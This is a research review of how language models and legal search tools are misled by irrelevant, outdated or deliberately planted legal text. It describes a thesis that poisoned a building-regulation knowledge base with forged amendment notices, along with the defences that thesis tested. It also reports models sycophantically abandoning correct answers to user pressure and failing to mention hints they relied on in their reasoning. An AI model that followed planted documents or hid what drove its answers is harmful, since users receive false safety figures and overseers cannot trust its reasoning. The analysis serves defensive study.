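By the citation sycophancy index, six of the seven models resist false text better in medicine than in law. Mistral's index is 36% in medicine and 16% in law, although it was less accurate in medicine when given false text (13.0% against 19.5%). The index rises with a model's error rate on true text, and Mistral's stayed high in medicine because the original passages barely helped it.

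Even the raw scores are hard to compare, because the tasks differ in several ways:

- **What the model can know.** The legal questions are supposed to be unanswerable without the documents. The exam questions are complete in themselves, and the models answered 63% to 87% of them correctly with no passage.
- **What the text does.** The EU acts are the law that decides the legal question. The medical passage is only background, and the exam question still describes the patient, so a model can notice that the two conflict.
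- **What the prompt asks for.** The legal prompt tells the model to work out how one act affects the other and to pay close attention to conditions and thresholds, which are the very details that someone may have altered. The medical prompt has no such instruction and warns that the passages may be "partially incorrect".
- **How the text changed.** The altered legal documents kept more of the original vocabulary but rearranged it more.

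The first three differences should all make models look more fragile in law, but four models did worse in medicine. That makes it harder to defend the claim that models are more fragile in law. It doesn't establish that they are more fragile in medicine, since nobody has tested both subjects with matching questions and prompts.

Other medical research gives little reason to expect models to resist misleading context. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* found GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 about equally vulnerable to hostile documents among health search results, though models were considerably more robust on COVID-19 questions.

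*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that the models showed no resistance to adversarial documents in the worst settings.

The break-even calculation suggests that searching is the riskier choice in medicine. Gemini gains only 2.8 points from an original medical passage and loses 68.1 from an altered one, so a search would have to return genuine text 96% of the time to be worthwhile, compared with 68% for the EU acts. For GPT-OSS 120B, the thresholds are 93% and 62%. A model that can already answer most exam questions often doesn't need the passage, but a lawyer's question about a 1983 fishing regulation usually can't be answered without its text.

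## Irrelevant, outdated and planted provisions in legal search

A search system can give a model the wrong law even without tampering, because a provision can resemble a question without applying to it. Mistakes can also arise from the wording of the question, or when the system ranks the results, fits them into a prompt and has the model write an answer.

### From question to answer

If the factory worker asks a legal research tool what he faces for the fire, he will probably mention the fire and the conveyor belt but not "production safety rules", the words that would lead to Article 134. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in searches of Canadian case law. Its 532 questions imitate lawyers and laypeople, and basic search systems always ranked the relevant cases higher for the lawyer-style questions. Drafting an answer and searching again with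 the draft narrowed the gap, probably because the draft used legal terms.

Next, the system compares the question with the stored text. One of Zhao and colleagues' hypothetical users wants to stop a former partner who keeps entering the user's house, even after the police got involved. Two search systems returned a murder case in which police officers entered a suspect's trailer without permission. A third returned a case about someone who had abused a partner for years and threatened to kill her in a stairwell. Both cases share a subject with the question, but neither concerns the penalty for a former partner who keeps entering someone's home.

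Similar statutes also mislead legal AI models. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* describes an Indian case in which section 465 of the penal code applied but section 467 did not, although both concern forgery.

A similarity search returns its nearest matches even when nothing in the collection is relevant. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked the research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool described a real case that a different judge had decided.

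Many search systems use a second model to reorder the results they retrieve. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that gave passages invented publication dates without changing their content. The ranking models moved passages with recent dates up the list. For a question about conduct in 2010, this preference could place the law in force that year below the law that replaced it.

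Only the highest-ranked few passages go into the prompt, and they may be excerpts from longer documents. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence for a regulatory question often lies in several linked documents, which ordinary searches miss, and that models often make things up when they have only part of it. For example, the definition of intent in the Chinese code is in Article 14, not the arson article, so a search for fires is unlikely to return it.

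### How much of the error comes from the search?

The model can still misread good documents, so Zhao and colleagues measured the two problems separately. Three models answered each question twice, once with the cases legal experts had relied on and once with search results. The table shows the percentage of the models' claims that matched the expert's answer and the percentage that the supplied documents supported.

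| Model | Matched expert, experts' cases | Matched expert, search results | Supported, experts' cases | Supported, search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1 | 43.3 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 62.8 | 49.1 | 79.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 | 74.9 | 71.0 |

Switching to search results lowered the models' agreement with the experts by 14 to 16 points, but lowered the documents' support for their answers by only 2 to 5. The models kept to their documents about as well as before, but the documents were less useful. A tool that checks its answers only against the documents it retrieved would therefore miss most of this loss.

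The loss may be smaller than it looks, because a different case can support an equally good answer. Experts who reviewed the search results for 30 questions found relevant cases missing from the answer key. But the evaluation largely ignored each case's date and court rank, so it could count an outdated decision as a good result.

Some of the unsupported claims were harmless, such as a concluding remark. From two samples of 25, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8% to 29% of all claims were hallucinations. The upper figure matches the share of Qwen's claims that the search results did not support, which would mean counting all of those as hallucinations. In one sample, roughly 40% of the unsupported claims were hallucinations, and the lower figure matches 40% of the smallest unsupported share, which was about 20%.

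### Commercial tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools that use RAG. They fixed 202 questions in advance:

- 80 on general legal research, including bar exam questions
- 70 whose answers depend on the court or the date
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise

Between March and May 2024 they put these to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source, even a real one, that did not support the claim.

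Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on 33%, and GPT-4 without search on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at a rate close to Lexis+ AI's, but only because it gave no complete answer to 62% of the questions. Among direct answers, about a fifth of those from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with almost half of those from Westlaw's tool and almost half of those from Ask Practical Law AI.

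Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Under this rule, an answer fails if it contains a single false statement, so length alone would raise Westlaw's failure rate.

Accuracy was highest on the questions with a false premise. Lexis+ AI corrected a false premise about a filing deadline and cited the amended statute. Retrieved text may help a model contradict a user, though 22 questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

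Many of the errors came from misreading real cases:

| Error | Example from Westlaw's tool |
|---|---|
| Reversing what a court held | It cited *Robers v. United States* for the view that taking back collateral counts as the return of part of a fraudulent loan. The Supreme Court held the opposite. |
| Confusing a party with the court | It reported that an appeals court had found a federal provision unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, and the court rejected it. |
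| Confusing the rank of courts | It reported that Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which is impossible. |

Magesh and colleagues think legal search is especially hard because a passage's relevance depends on more than its text. The passage may come from the wrong state or the wrong year, or apply only under a special condition. The tools are closed, so an outsider often cannot tell whether the search missed the right passage or the model misread it.

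The rates are for products from early 2024. LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions.

### Fifty state laws in 2026

A newer audit suggests that wrong law still reaches users. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that compare the laws of all fifty US states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The answer key came from a survey by US Department of Labor attorneys, who spend over six months on each edition.

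Precision and recall in the table refer to the "yes" answers.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary RAG system | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a research tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. Their accuracy is even less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "no" would have scored around 60%. This estimate is based on Westlaw AI's 596 wrong "yes" answers. Its precision was 50%, so it gave about as many right ones, and its recall was 91%, so the correct answer was "yes" for roughly 650 questions, or 40% of the total.

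One set of questions was about whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states, relying on statutes about deducting child support, recovering overpaid unemployment benefits or arrangements between states. These are real provisions on related subjects, like the arson article in the factory case, but here the tool found them itself.

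The form of the query also affected the answers. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per query, so they had to cut most of the explanation accompanying each question. Some of Westlaw AI's errors may come from that limit.

The human survey also had gaps, and 135 of STARA's 181 apparent false positives turned out to be laws that the attorneys had missed. Counting these as correct raises STARA's accuracy to 92%. This figure is not comparable with the commercial scores, because only STARA received a full recheck, and some of the researchers had helped to build it. A full recheck would probably not have raised Westlaw AI's score much, since only 5 of its 47 apparent false positives on three sample topics were correct.

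The audit cannot show whether these products have improved since 2024, because it tested their survey functions on one area of law with yes-or-no answers, while Magesh and colleagues graded full replies on many subjects.

### Law from the wrong date

Some of STARA's errors came from expired rules that were still in the code. For Michigan, it reported a method of calculating benefits that covers only claims from before October 2000. The section containing this method is genuine and current, but the method no longer applies to new claims.

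More often, a legislature replaces the text, and a tool has to choose between versions. In one of Prior and colleagues' examples, set in March 2017, a German police officer suspects a driver of being drunk and orders a blood sample himself, although a judge is available. That was unlawful at the time. An amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 allows it for certain traffic offences, so anyone who applies today's text will get the case wrong.

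Their test has 312 such questions, which a language model wrote and legal experts selected from a pool of 697. Some depend on an amendment that came after the model's training ended, and others on an older version of the law. The researchers compared three main approaches: answering without documents, searching the web, and running a dated search. The dated search takes the date from the question, discards every version of the law that was not in force on that date, and looks for relevant provisions among the rest.

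The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks for the outcome and for applying the right version. It leaves out a second form of dated search, which gave similar results, and the questions that required several provisions.

| Model and question type | Outcome: no documents | Outcome: web | Outcome: dated search | Version: no documents | Version: web | Version: dated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
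| GPT-5.1, new law | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, new law | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 | 5.2 | 55.7 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2, older law | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 34.5 | 45.1 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older law | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 47.8 |

The outcome scores overstate the models' ability, because many questions have only two possible answers, "lawful" or "unlawful", and a guess on those is right half the time. Without documents, GPT-5.1 got 40% of the outcomes right, but none of its answers received full marks for legal reasoning.

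Dated search beat web search in every row, but it also used a curated collection of German statutes, so the difference can't be attributed to the date filter alone. Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some of the questions and report a "substantial drop in accuracy", but they give no figures, so how much the filter contributed is unknown.

Web search did worse on older law, probably because web pages mostly give the current text of a statute. Its scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) were 0.20 to 0.24 lower for facts before late October 2014 than for later ones. No other approach showed a significant gap.

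A date filter has limits. The test questions all contained a date, but a real user may not give one. The filter would also let through the expired Michigan rule, because the section that contains it is still in force. In criminal cases, some countries, including Germany and China, apply a later law to earlier conduct if the later law is milder. A filter set to the date of the offence would remove that law.

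### Statutes without the cases that limit them

A statute can be in the code with the right date and still not be good law, because a court has struck it down or narrowed it. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made it an offence to camp on state land without permission, and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the state's Supreme Court had struck the law down.

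Lexis+ AI made the same kind of mistake with a precedent. It presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision on searching a car for a driver's documents, as still valid, and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. In both answers, the tool cited a decision that contradicted the answer. Perhaps the search passed on only the part of each judgment that sets out the earlier law, without the part that rejects it.

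Another answer relied on the overruled abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* but cited a later case that describes the test. No court has overruled the later case, so checking the cited case's status would not reveal the error.

These examples do not show how often a missing precedent causes an error. *Reasoning Over Recall*, a blog post by kannan, summarises an attempt to measure this with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across 239 US cases, accuracy fell from 87% with no documents to 78% when the models received the statute but not the controlling case. The models never received both, so the drop might come from adding any text, rather than from the missing case. The experiment is worth repeating with better controls before anyone relies on its result.

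### Planted amendment notices

In the examples so far, the wrong law got in by accident, but someone who can add documents to a collection could also plant it there. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, is the most relevant study. It built a RAG system on the UK's Approved Documents, which are official guidance on meeting the building regulations, and measured the effect of adding false documents to the collection.

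In one part of the study, the false documents were notices of amendments that never took place. There were three:

| Subject | Real value | False value |
|---|---|---|
| Travel distance in a small block of flats | 4.5 m | 3.5 m |
| Width of certain escape stairs | 800 mm | 900 mm |
| Height of guarding at a roof edge | 1,100 mm | 1,000 mm |

The system gave 18 answers, three to each question with each of two collections. In every answer, it cited the false notice and presented the notice's value as the current rule. The third notice is the most dangerous because it lowers a safety barrier, but the system repeated the stricter values just as often.

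By the study's main measure, however, the attack never succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if the answer omitted the real value, contained the false one and was not a refusal. These answers included the real value, typically giving 800 mm as the width in the 2019 edition and then explaining that a 2026 amendment had changed it to 900 mm. The scoring program found the required number and marked 10 of the 18 answers correct and the other 8 partly correct, although a builder who followed any of them would have used the false figure.

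A better rule would be to check which value the answer presents as in force, and on what authority. Even then, the model may be unable to tell a forged amendment from a genuine one.

The system also confused versions when there was no attack. With each of two larger collections, it presented a rule as current in one of five scored questions although the rule had not yet taken effect. It never named the right source in the two questions that asked which document a value came from.

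A second experiment planted five passages asserting a false value for each of 150 questions. The model gave the false value in place of the real one for 33 questions (22%), but about 60% of the answers lacked the real value. The wrong answers sounded no less certain than the right ones. In a later run with planted passages, only 62% of the answers that the model gave its highest confidence rating were correct, compared with 91% without the passages.

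Other domains can be even more vulnerable. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) report attack success rates of 61% to 91% with one planted document per question, though they tested general-knowledge questions on small models with fairly small document collections.

### Keeping false documents out

He tested three defences, alone and together. The first filters the search results against a list of approved documents. The second compares each sentence of the answer with the evidence it cites, and replaces the answer with advice to check the original if the evidence does not clearly support it. The third, which looks for contradictions in the system's map of related concepts, had no measurable effect. The table gives the results for the first two.

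| Defence | Attack success | Refused, attacked questions | Correct, attacked questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Approved list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Sentence check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

Using both defences reduced the attack success rate to zero, mainly because the system refused three quarters of the attacked questions. It also refused or wrongly answered most ordinary questions. The approved list alone let a few attacks through but doubled the number of correct answers. An attack success rate therefore means little without the refusal rate and the accuracy on ordinary questions.

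These results come from a different attack, on the map of concepts. Nobody tested the defences against the false amendment notices, and the approved list may not have stopped them. The list blocks passages from unapproved documents, but the system had already used those documents to write short descriptions of concepts, and the descriptions do not record their source. In a test in the thesis, the wording of a genuine amendment left off the list still reached the model for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be checked.

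He's thesis therefore proposes checking documents before the system processes them. Every addition, including an official amendment, would need to come through an authenticated channel. The system would record the source of its descriptions and the edition and start date of each rule, and its answers would state that edition and date. A qualified person would still confirm any value that affects safety. The full design was not built or tested in the thesis.

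### Do the results carry over to statutes and courts?

The result about false notices probably applies best to numerical legal rules, such as filing deadlines, sentencing thresholds and minimum wages. Legislatures amend these, just as the government changes building guidance, and a research tool has to accept genuine changes to be useful. Models also tend to confuse versions of the German statutes, which contained no planted text.

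The effect of a planted document on a question like the factory worker's is less clear. A false notice about a stair width settles the question in one line. To turn the worker's case into arson, a false document would have to change how the model classifies his state of mind, and it would compete with many genuine provisions and judgments. The main collection in He's study contained only two documents, and the larger ones had 70 and 192. The study used one model and three false notices, so 18 out of 18 is not an estimate of how often legal AI systems in general would fail.

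A stranger cannot easily add a statute to a commercial publisher's database, but a law firm's own files, shared folders and the open web are less protected. A firm may routinely add an opponent's brief to its collection.

Approved sources are also a weaker safeguard for case law than for building rules. A list of official publications can exclude a forged amendment, but it would not exclude the Georgia divorce order that relied on invented cases, because a real court issued it.

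## Why models defer to a cited authority

A model may give up a correct answer because of who contradicts it, where in the prompt the contradiction appears, or how well someone argues for it. It may also have learned in training to agree, know too little law to see the error, or have good reason to trust the text it receives. Several of these explanations can be true of one model, but they predict different things:

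| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Status of the speaker | A judge's opinion misleads more than a pupil's, even if both name the same charge |
| Position | The same sentence does more harm in some parts of the prompt than in others |
| Persuasive argument | Good arguments win more often than poor ones, and a bare assertion has little effect |
| Training that rewards agreement and guessing | The model gives way most readily to its user and seldom declines to answer |
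| Lack of legal knowledge | The model resists when it knows the correct law |
| Reasonable trust | The model follows sources that are usually right and ignores those that are not |

### A pupil, a lawyer and a judge

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of a speaker's status by adding one sentence to the end of the facts, such as "A judge thought that the perpetrator committed arson". The sentence always named a similar but wrong charge and gave no reasons. In a related attack, they added only that the perpetrator had committed the other offence in the past, which they consider irrelevant to the present charge. The table gives the performance drop ratio in per cent.

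| Model | Original accuracy | Past offence | Pupil | Layperson | Law student | Lawyer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 77.7 | 7.59 | 8.49 | 8.88 | 16.99 | 21.49 | 19.31 |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4 | 7.08 | 12.53 | 18.12 | 21.53 | 32.29 | 29.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1 | 1.64 | 18.48 | 18.18 | 23.40 | 21.31 | 28.76 |
| LLaMA3 | 67.9 | 36.38 | 37.70 | 39.62 | 40.06 | 42.86 | 44.18 |
| Farui | 84.9 | 5.06 | 12.49 | 11.90 | 20.38 | 22.26 | 34.63 |

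The paper's table of methods appears to swap the judge's and lawyer's sentences. If the experiment had the same mistake, Farui's 34.63% drop would be the result for the lawyer's sentence. The main pattern would still hold, because the sentences for both professions did more harm than those for a pupil or a layperson in every model.

Status explains only part of the drop in accuracy. On average, the pupil's opinion caused 57% of the drop that the judge's did, and in LLaMA3 it caused 85%. LLaMA3 lost almost as much accuracy when the sentence mentioned only a past offence, so most of its drop probably came from naming the wrong charge at all.

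Farui, the legal model, responded much more to the cited authority's rank. An inapplicable statute reduced its performance by 2.94%, the smallest drop of any model, and Hu and colleagues conclude that legal models are more robust than general ones. But the judge's opinion reduced Farui's performance more than that of any other model except LLaMA3. Perhaps this is because, in the legal material used for Farui's extra training, a judge's view of the charge usually becomes the verdict.

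Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, ran a similar test on English-language law exam questions and included endorsements of the right answer, which the expert-opinion attack lacks. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, answered 46% of the questions correctly by itself. Its accuracy changed as follows when the prompt said that someone favoured a particular answer:

| Who favoured the answer | Accuracy if that answer was right | Accuracy if it was wrong |
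|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate law student | 74.4% | 31.3% |
| Third-year law student | 85.1% | 20.6% |
| Law clerk | 83.3% | 24.5% |
| Senior legal counsel | 98.2% | 6.3% |

The model also became more certain of its answers when senior counsel was wrong. The law clerk ranks slightly out of order, possibly because "clerk" can sound like an office job.

### Where the opinion appears

Hu and colleagues also inserted the expert's opinion at different points between the prompt's sentences. It did the most harm at the beginning and the end, and the least in the middle. They attribute the smaller effect in the middle to language models' known tendency to overlook the middle of a long prompt.

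A judge's opinion is equally informative wherever it appears in the prompt, so neither status nor reasonable trust predicts an effect of position. Position cannot explain the gap between the pupil and the judge, because their sentences were in the same place. The harm at the edges of the prompt may come from being next to the instructions and the answer options rather than from being first or last.

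### Persuasion by argument

Unlike the imaginary experts, advocates give reasons. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much the quality of advocates' arguments affects a model acting as judge. They used 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, each for one side. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, then decided about 24,000 trials. Each trial contained the facts and one argument per side, from different advocates.

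Each advocate appeared at random on either side of each case, so if arguments made no difference, every advocate would win about half the time. The measure of persuadability for a pair of advocates is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are their wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 90 trials out of 100, p is (90 − 10) / 200 = 0.4. Adding p to one half gives the better advocate's win rate, here 90%.

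Suttle and Lillis also tried one-sided persuasion. A model first decided the case with no arguments, then received an argument for the opposite side, either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to its first answer. The table shows five of the set-ups.

| Judge model | Better advocate wins, average pair | Better advocate wins, most unequal pair | Changed its answer, fresh prompt | Changed its answer, user's reply |
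|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 60% | 73% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more thinking (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 82% | 77% |

Every judge model favoured the better advocates to a statistically significant degree. GPT-5-nano looks the most independent when given both sides' arguments, but it changed its decision about four times in five when given only one side's. It was probably bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so two opposing arguments roughly cancelled out. Swapping the order of the parties reversed 58% of its decisions.

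The effect of order is less certain for the best models. Reversing the parties changed 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions. Suttle and Lillis treat this as more than ordinary instability because the model gave its usual answer 92% of the time when given no arguments. But two runs of such a model could disagree by chance in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 14.7% of cases. The effect is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time. That allows at most 5.8% disagreement by chance, yet reversing the parties changed 18% of its decisions.

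It is harder to say what made an argument persuasive. When given a summary of the arguments from the real case, GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, won 56% to 68% of trials against a copy of itself without one, so legal content had some effect. But two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of them, and neither ranked GPT-4o last.

These cases have no agreed right answer, and the advocates were told to be honest, so a changed decision is not necessarily a mistake. The study shows that models respond to arguments, and to some features of them that lawyers may not value. It can't explain why models believed a pupil who offered no argument.

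### Agreement with the user and deference to a source

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people prefer answers that agree with them, training will reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's jump from 11% to 55% fits this explanation well, because the argument was the same in both versions but in the second a user openly disagreed with the model. GPT-5.1 moved slightly in the other direction, so the tendency is not universal.

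Models may treat a retrieved notice or a quoted statute differently from the user's opinion. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models the same wrong answers to trivia questions, attributed either to a "verified source" or to a user claiming to be a domain expert. The verified source overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models, and in most models it had more effect than the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both. In the open models, a hedged suggestion from a source did less harm than a verified one naming the same answer.

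In the open models, the same researchers then found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished prompts with a source's endorsement from neutral ones, and subtracted it. They did the same for the user's endorsement. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern lowered agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and with a wrong user by 16.8. Removing the user pattern lowered agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and with a wrong user by 41.6. The two effects were less distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user pattern did.

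So deferring to sources and agreeing with users are overlapping but different tendencies. A legal search model trained to contradict a client who wrongly calls a charge arson might still accept a forged amendment. However, the experiment used trivia, and nobody seems to have repeated it with statutes.

Molfetta and colleagues asked models to pick out the three incorrect options in multiple-choice legal questions instead of the correct one, and report that some showed "unexpected resilience". They infer that looking for falsehoods interrupts a tendency to agree with the context. But the questions in this test came with no context, so there was no authority to agree with. Any effect was also small. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 87.3% on the standard legal questions and between 83.1% and 88.5% in every format that kept both the question and a correct option, including this one. A better test would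 put an altered statute in the prompt and ask models to find the incorrect options.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model trained or selected on such scores will learn to answer when it should decline. That could explain why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it chooses the charge that a judge suggested. Guesses would be spread over all the options, whereas the altered EU texts pushed most models well below the score for blind guessing.

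### Knowing the law and still following the text

The false-premise tests on Islamic and Saudi law suggest that models sometimes defer out of ignorance. But ignorance cannot be the main cause when a model has just answered correctly. Kumar and Chopra counted only answers that were right before the source contradicted them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned at least 80% of its correct answers from memory when given altered EU acts. A single right answer can still be a lucky guess, so legal experiments would benefit from the stricter standard in *Task Matters* (2025), which counts a model as holding a belief only if it gives the same answer to every wording of the question and rejects the alternatives.

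A model's memory of the law is also less reliable than its accuracy alone suggests. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a conflict between memory and the prompt from a conflict within memory, which is likely when a fact changes over time. Training data may contain several versions of an amended statute, so a model could have learned both the old and the new maximum sentence. A forged figure in the prompt would then only have to override an uncertain memory.

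The three jurisdictions in the persuadability study allow a rough test of whether knowing the law makes a model harder to persuade. Suttle and Lillis assumed that models know more US law than Irish law. The quality of the advocate mattered more in the US cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, though only 13 of the 40 showed significant variation between jurisdictions. Knowing the law may help a model recognise good arguments as well as resist bad ones.

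### When deference is reasonable

Suppose a model and a judge each choose one of four charges. The model is right with probability *a* and the judge with probability *b*, their errors are independent, and each wrong charge is equally likely. When they disagree, the odds that the judge is right rather than the model are

*b*(1 − *a*) : *a*(1 − *b*)

These odds favour the judge whenever *b* is greater than *a*. Farui's accuracy was 84.9%, so if judges are right 95% of the time, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 in the judge's favour. If pupils are right 40% of the time, the odds are more than 8 to 1 against the pupil.

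By this standard, Farui's large drop in the judge condition is partly a sensible response to an unusual situation in which the judge is always wrong. The correct charges in J&H also come from real judgments, so a judge's opinion is a particularly good clue to them. But reasonable trust does not explain why LLaMA3 lost 37.70% of its accuracy when the opinion came from a pupil, because such a weak opinion should change the answer only when the model is nearly undecided.

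Applying the earlier calculation for search systems to Gemma's results on the law exam questions shows that senior counsel's opinion improves its accuracy if counsel is right more than (46 − 6.3) / (98.2 − 6.3) = 43% of the time. Real counsel would surely do better than that, so deferring to them improves Gemma's accuracy, although an attacker could exploit this deference.

Like *LawShift*, *FIDES* (2026) treats following the supplied text as correct. It aims to make answers more faithful to retrieved documents, and its test data include passages that researchers edited to contradict what the model learned in training. For these passages, the faithful answer is the one the edited text implies. On one set of questions about such passages, an existing method raised Llama 2's rate of faithful answers from 69% to 81%. In a test of forged law, the same change would count as a failure.

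Models are also more likely to follow a document that looks convincing. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies that seemed to disagree. Models answered from memory 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in a passage, but followed the passage 96% of the time when it was fluent and coherent. The paper also cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% when it answered from memory to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction. An altered regulation that keeps its title, numbering and official style is more like the fluent passages than the ones with a swapped name.

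### Do reasoning models rationalise false authority?

Molfetta and colleagues suggest that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are more likely to rationalise false law they are given than to question it. Their evidence is that the GPT-OSS models, which reason, scored lower on altered EU texts than Llama-3.1 and Mistral-3, which do not.

Those models differ in more than reasoning, and the study never varied the amount of reasoning within one model. It set GPT-OSS to "low" effort and gave Gemini a comparable reasoning budget. The GPT-OSS models were by far the most resistant to altered medical passages, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to rationalise.

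Comparing the same model with and without thinking gives the hypothesis little support. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did this for four models, measuring how much more they relied on a source with a plausible account of its methods than on one with a minimal account. With thinking on, the gap went from 0.48 to 0.53 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.35 to 0.33 in Claude Haiku 4.5. It grew most in Qwen3, from 0.11 to 0.24, but only because thinking made Qwen3 rely less on the source with the minimal account. The paper concludes that reasoning neither causes the misplaced trust nor corrects it.

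In Suttle and Lillis's one-sided tests, the set-up with more reasoning changed its answer less often in 13 of 20 comparisons, which is close enough to half that it could be chance. *Who Endorsed It?* found its reasoning models about as susceptible as the others, but it took the answers directly from the models' scores for each option, so the models apparently could not reason first.

Research on mathematics points the other way. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) found that three reasoning models sometimes disregarded correct solutions in the prompt and reached a wrong answer. The location of misleading text may also matter. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models could identify unhelpful thoughts when asked, but struggled to recover when researchers inserted the same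 thoughts into their reasoning.

Reading the chain of thought will not settle the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's reasoning steps on mathematics problems had almost no effect on its answer. A model might therefore write a careful defence of the arson charge after a judge's opinion had already determined its answer, or follow the opinion without mentioning it.

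Switching reasoning off is also harder than it sounds. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the supposedly non-reasoning model from writing out its reasoning. For the most accurate model they tested, reasoning seemed to add 2.7 points when they only asked the non-reasoning version for a direct answer, but 16.0 points when they forced it to give one.

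Reasoning can also change how often a model answers. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash declined more than 58% of the questions with thinking off. It gave more false answers with thinking on, partly because it answered more of the questions.

A proper test of the hypothesis would therefore need to:

- use one model and change only its reasoning, with a forced direct answer as the comparison;
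- keep the question, the false text and its position the same;
- include only questions that the model answers correctly and consistently from memory in both modes;
- run each question with no added text, with the true text and with the false text, several times each;
- let the model decline in both modes, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The run with the true text is essential because reasoning might make a model follow true and false statutes more often by the same amount. In that case, reasoning has increased the model's reliance on documents in general, not its tendency to rationalise false ones.

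The test should also include an inapplicable statute and an altered one. More reasoning should help mainly with the inapplicable statute, because a model can check it against the facts but usually can't check an altered one that way. If more reasoning made models worse at both, the rationalising hypothesis would have much stronger support than it has now.

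## Prompting, legal training and formal checks of whether a statute applies

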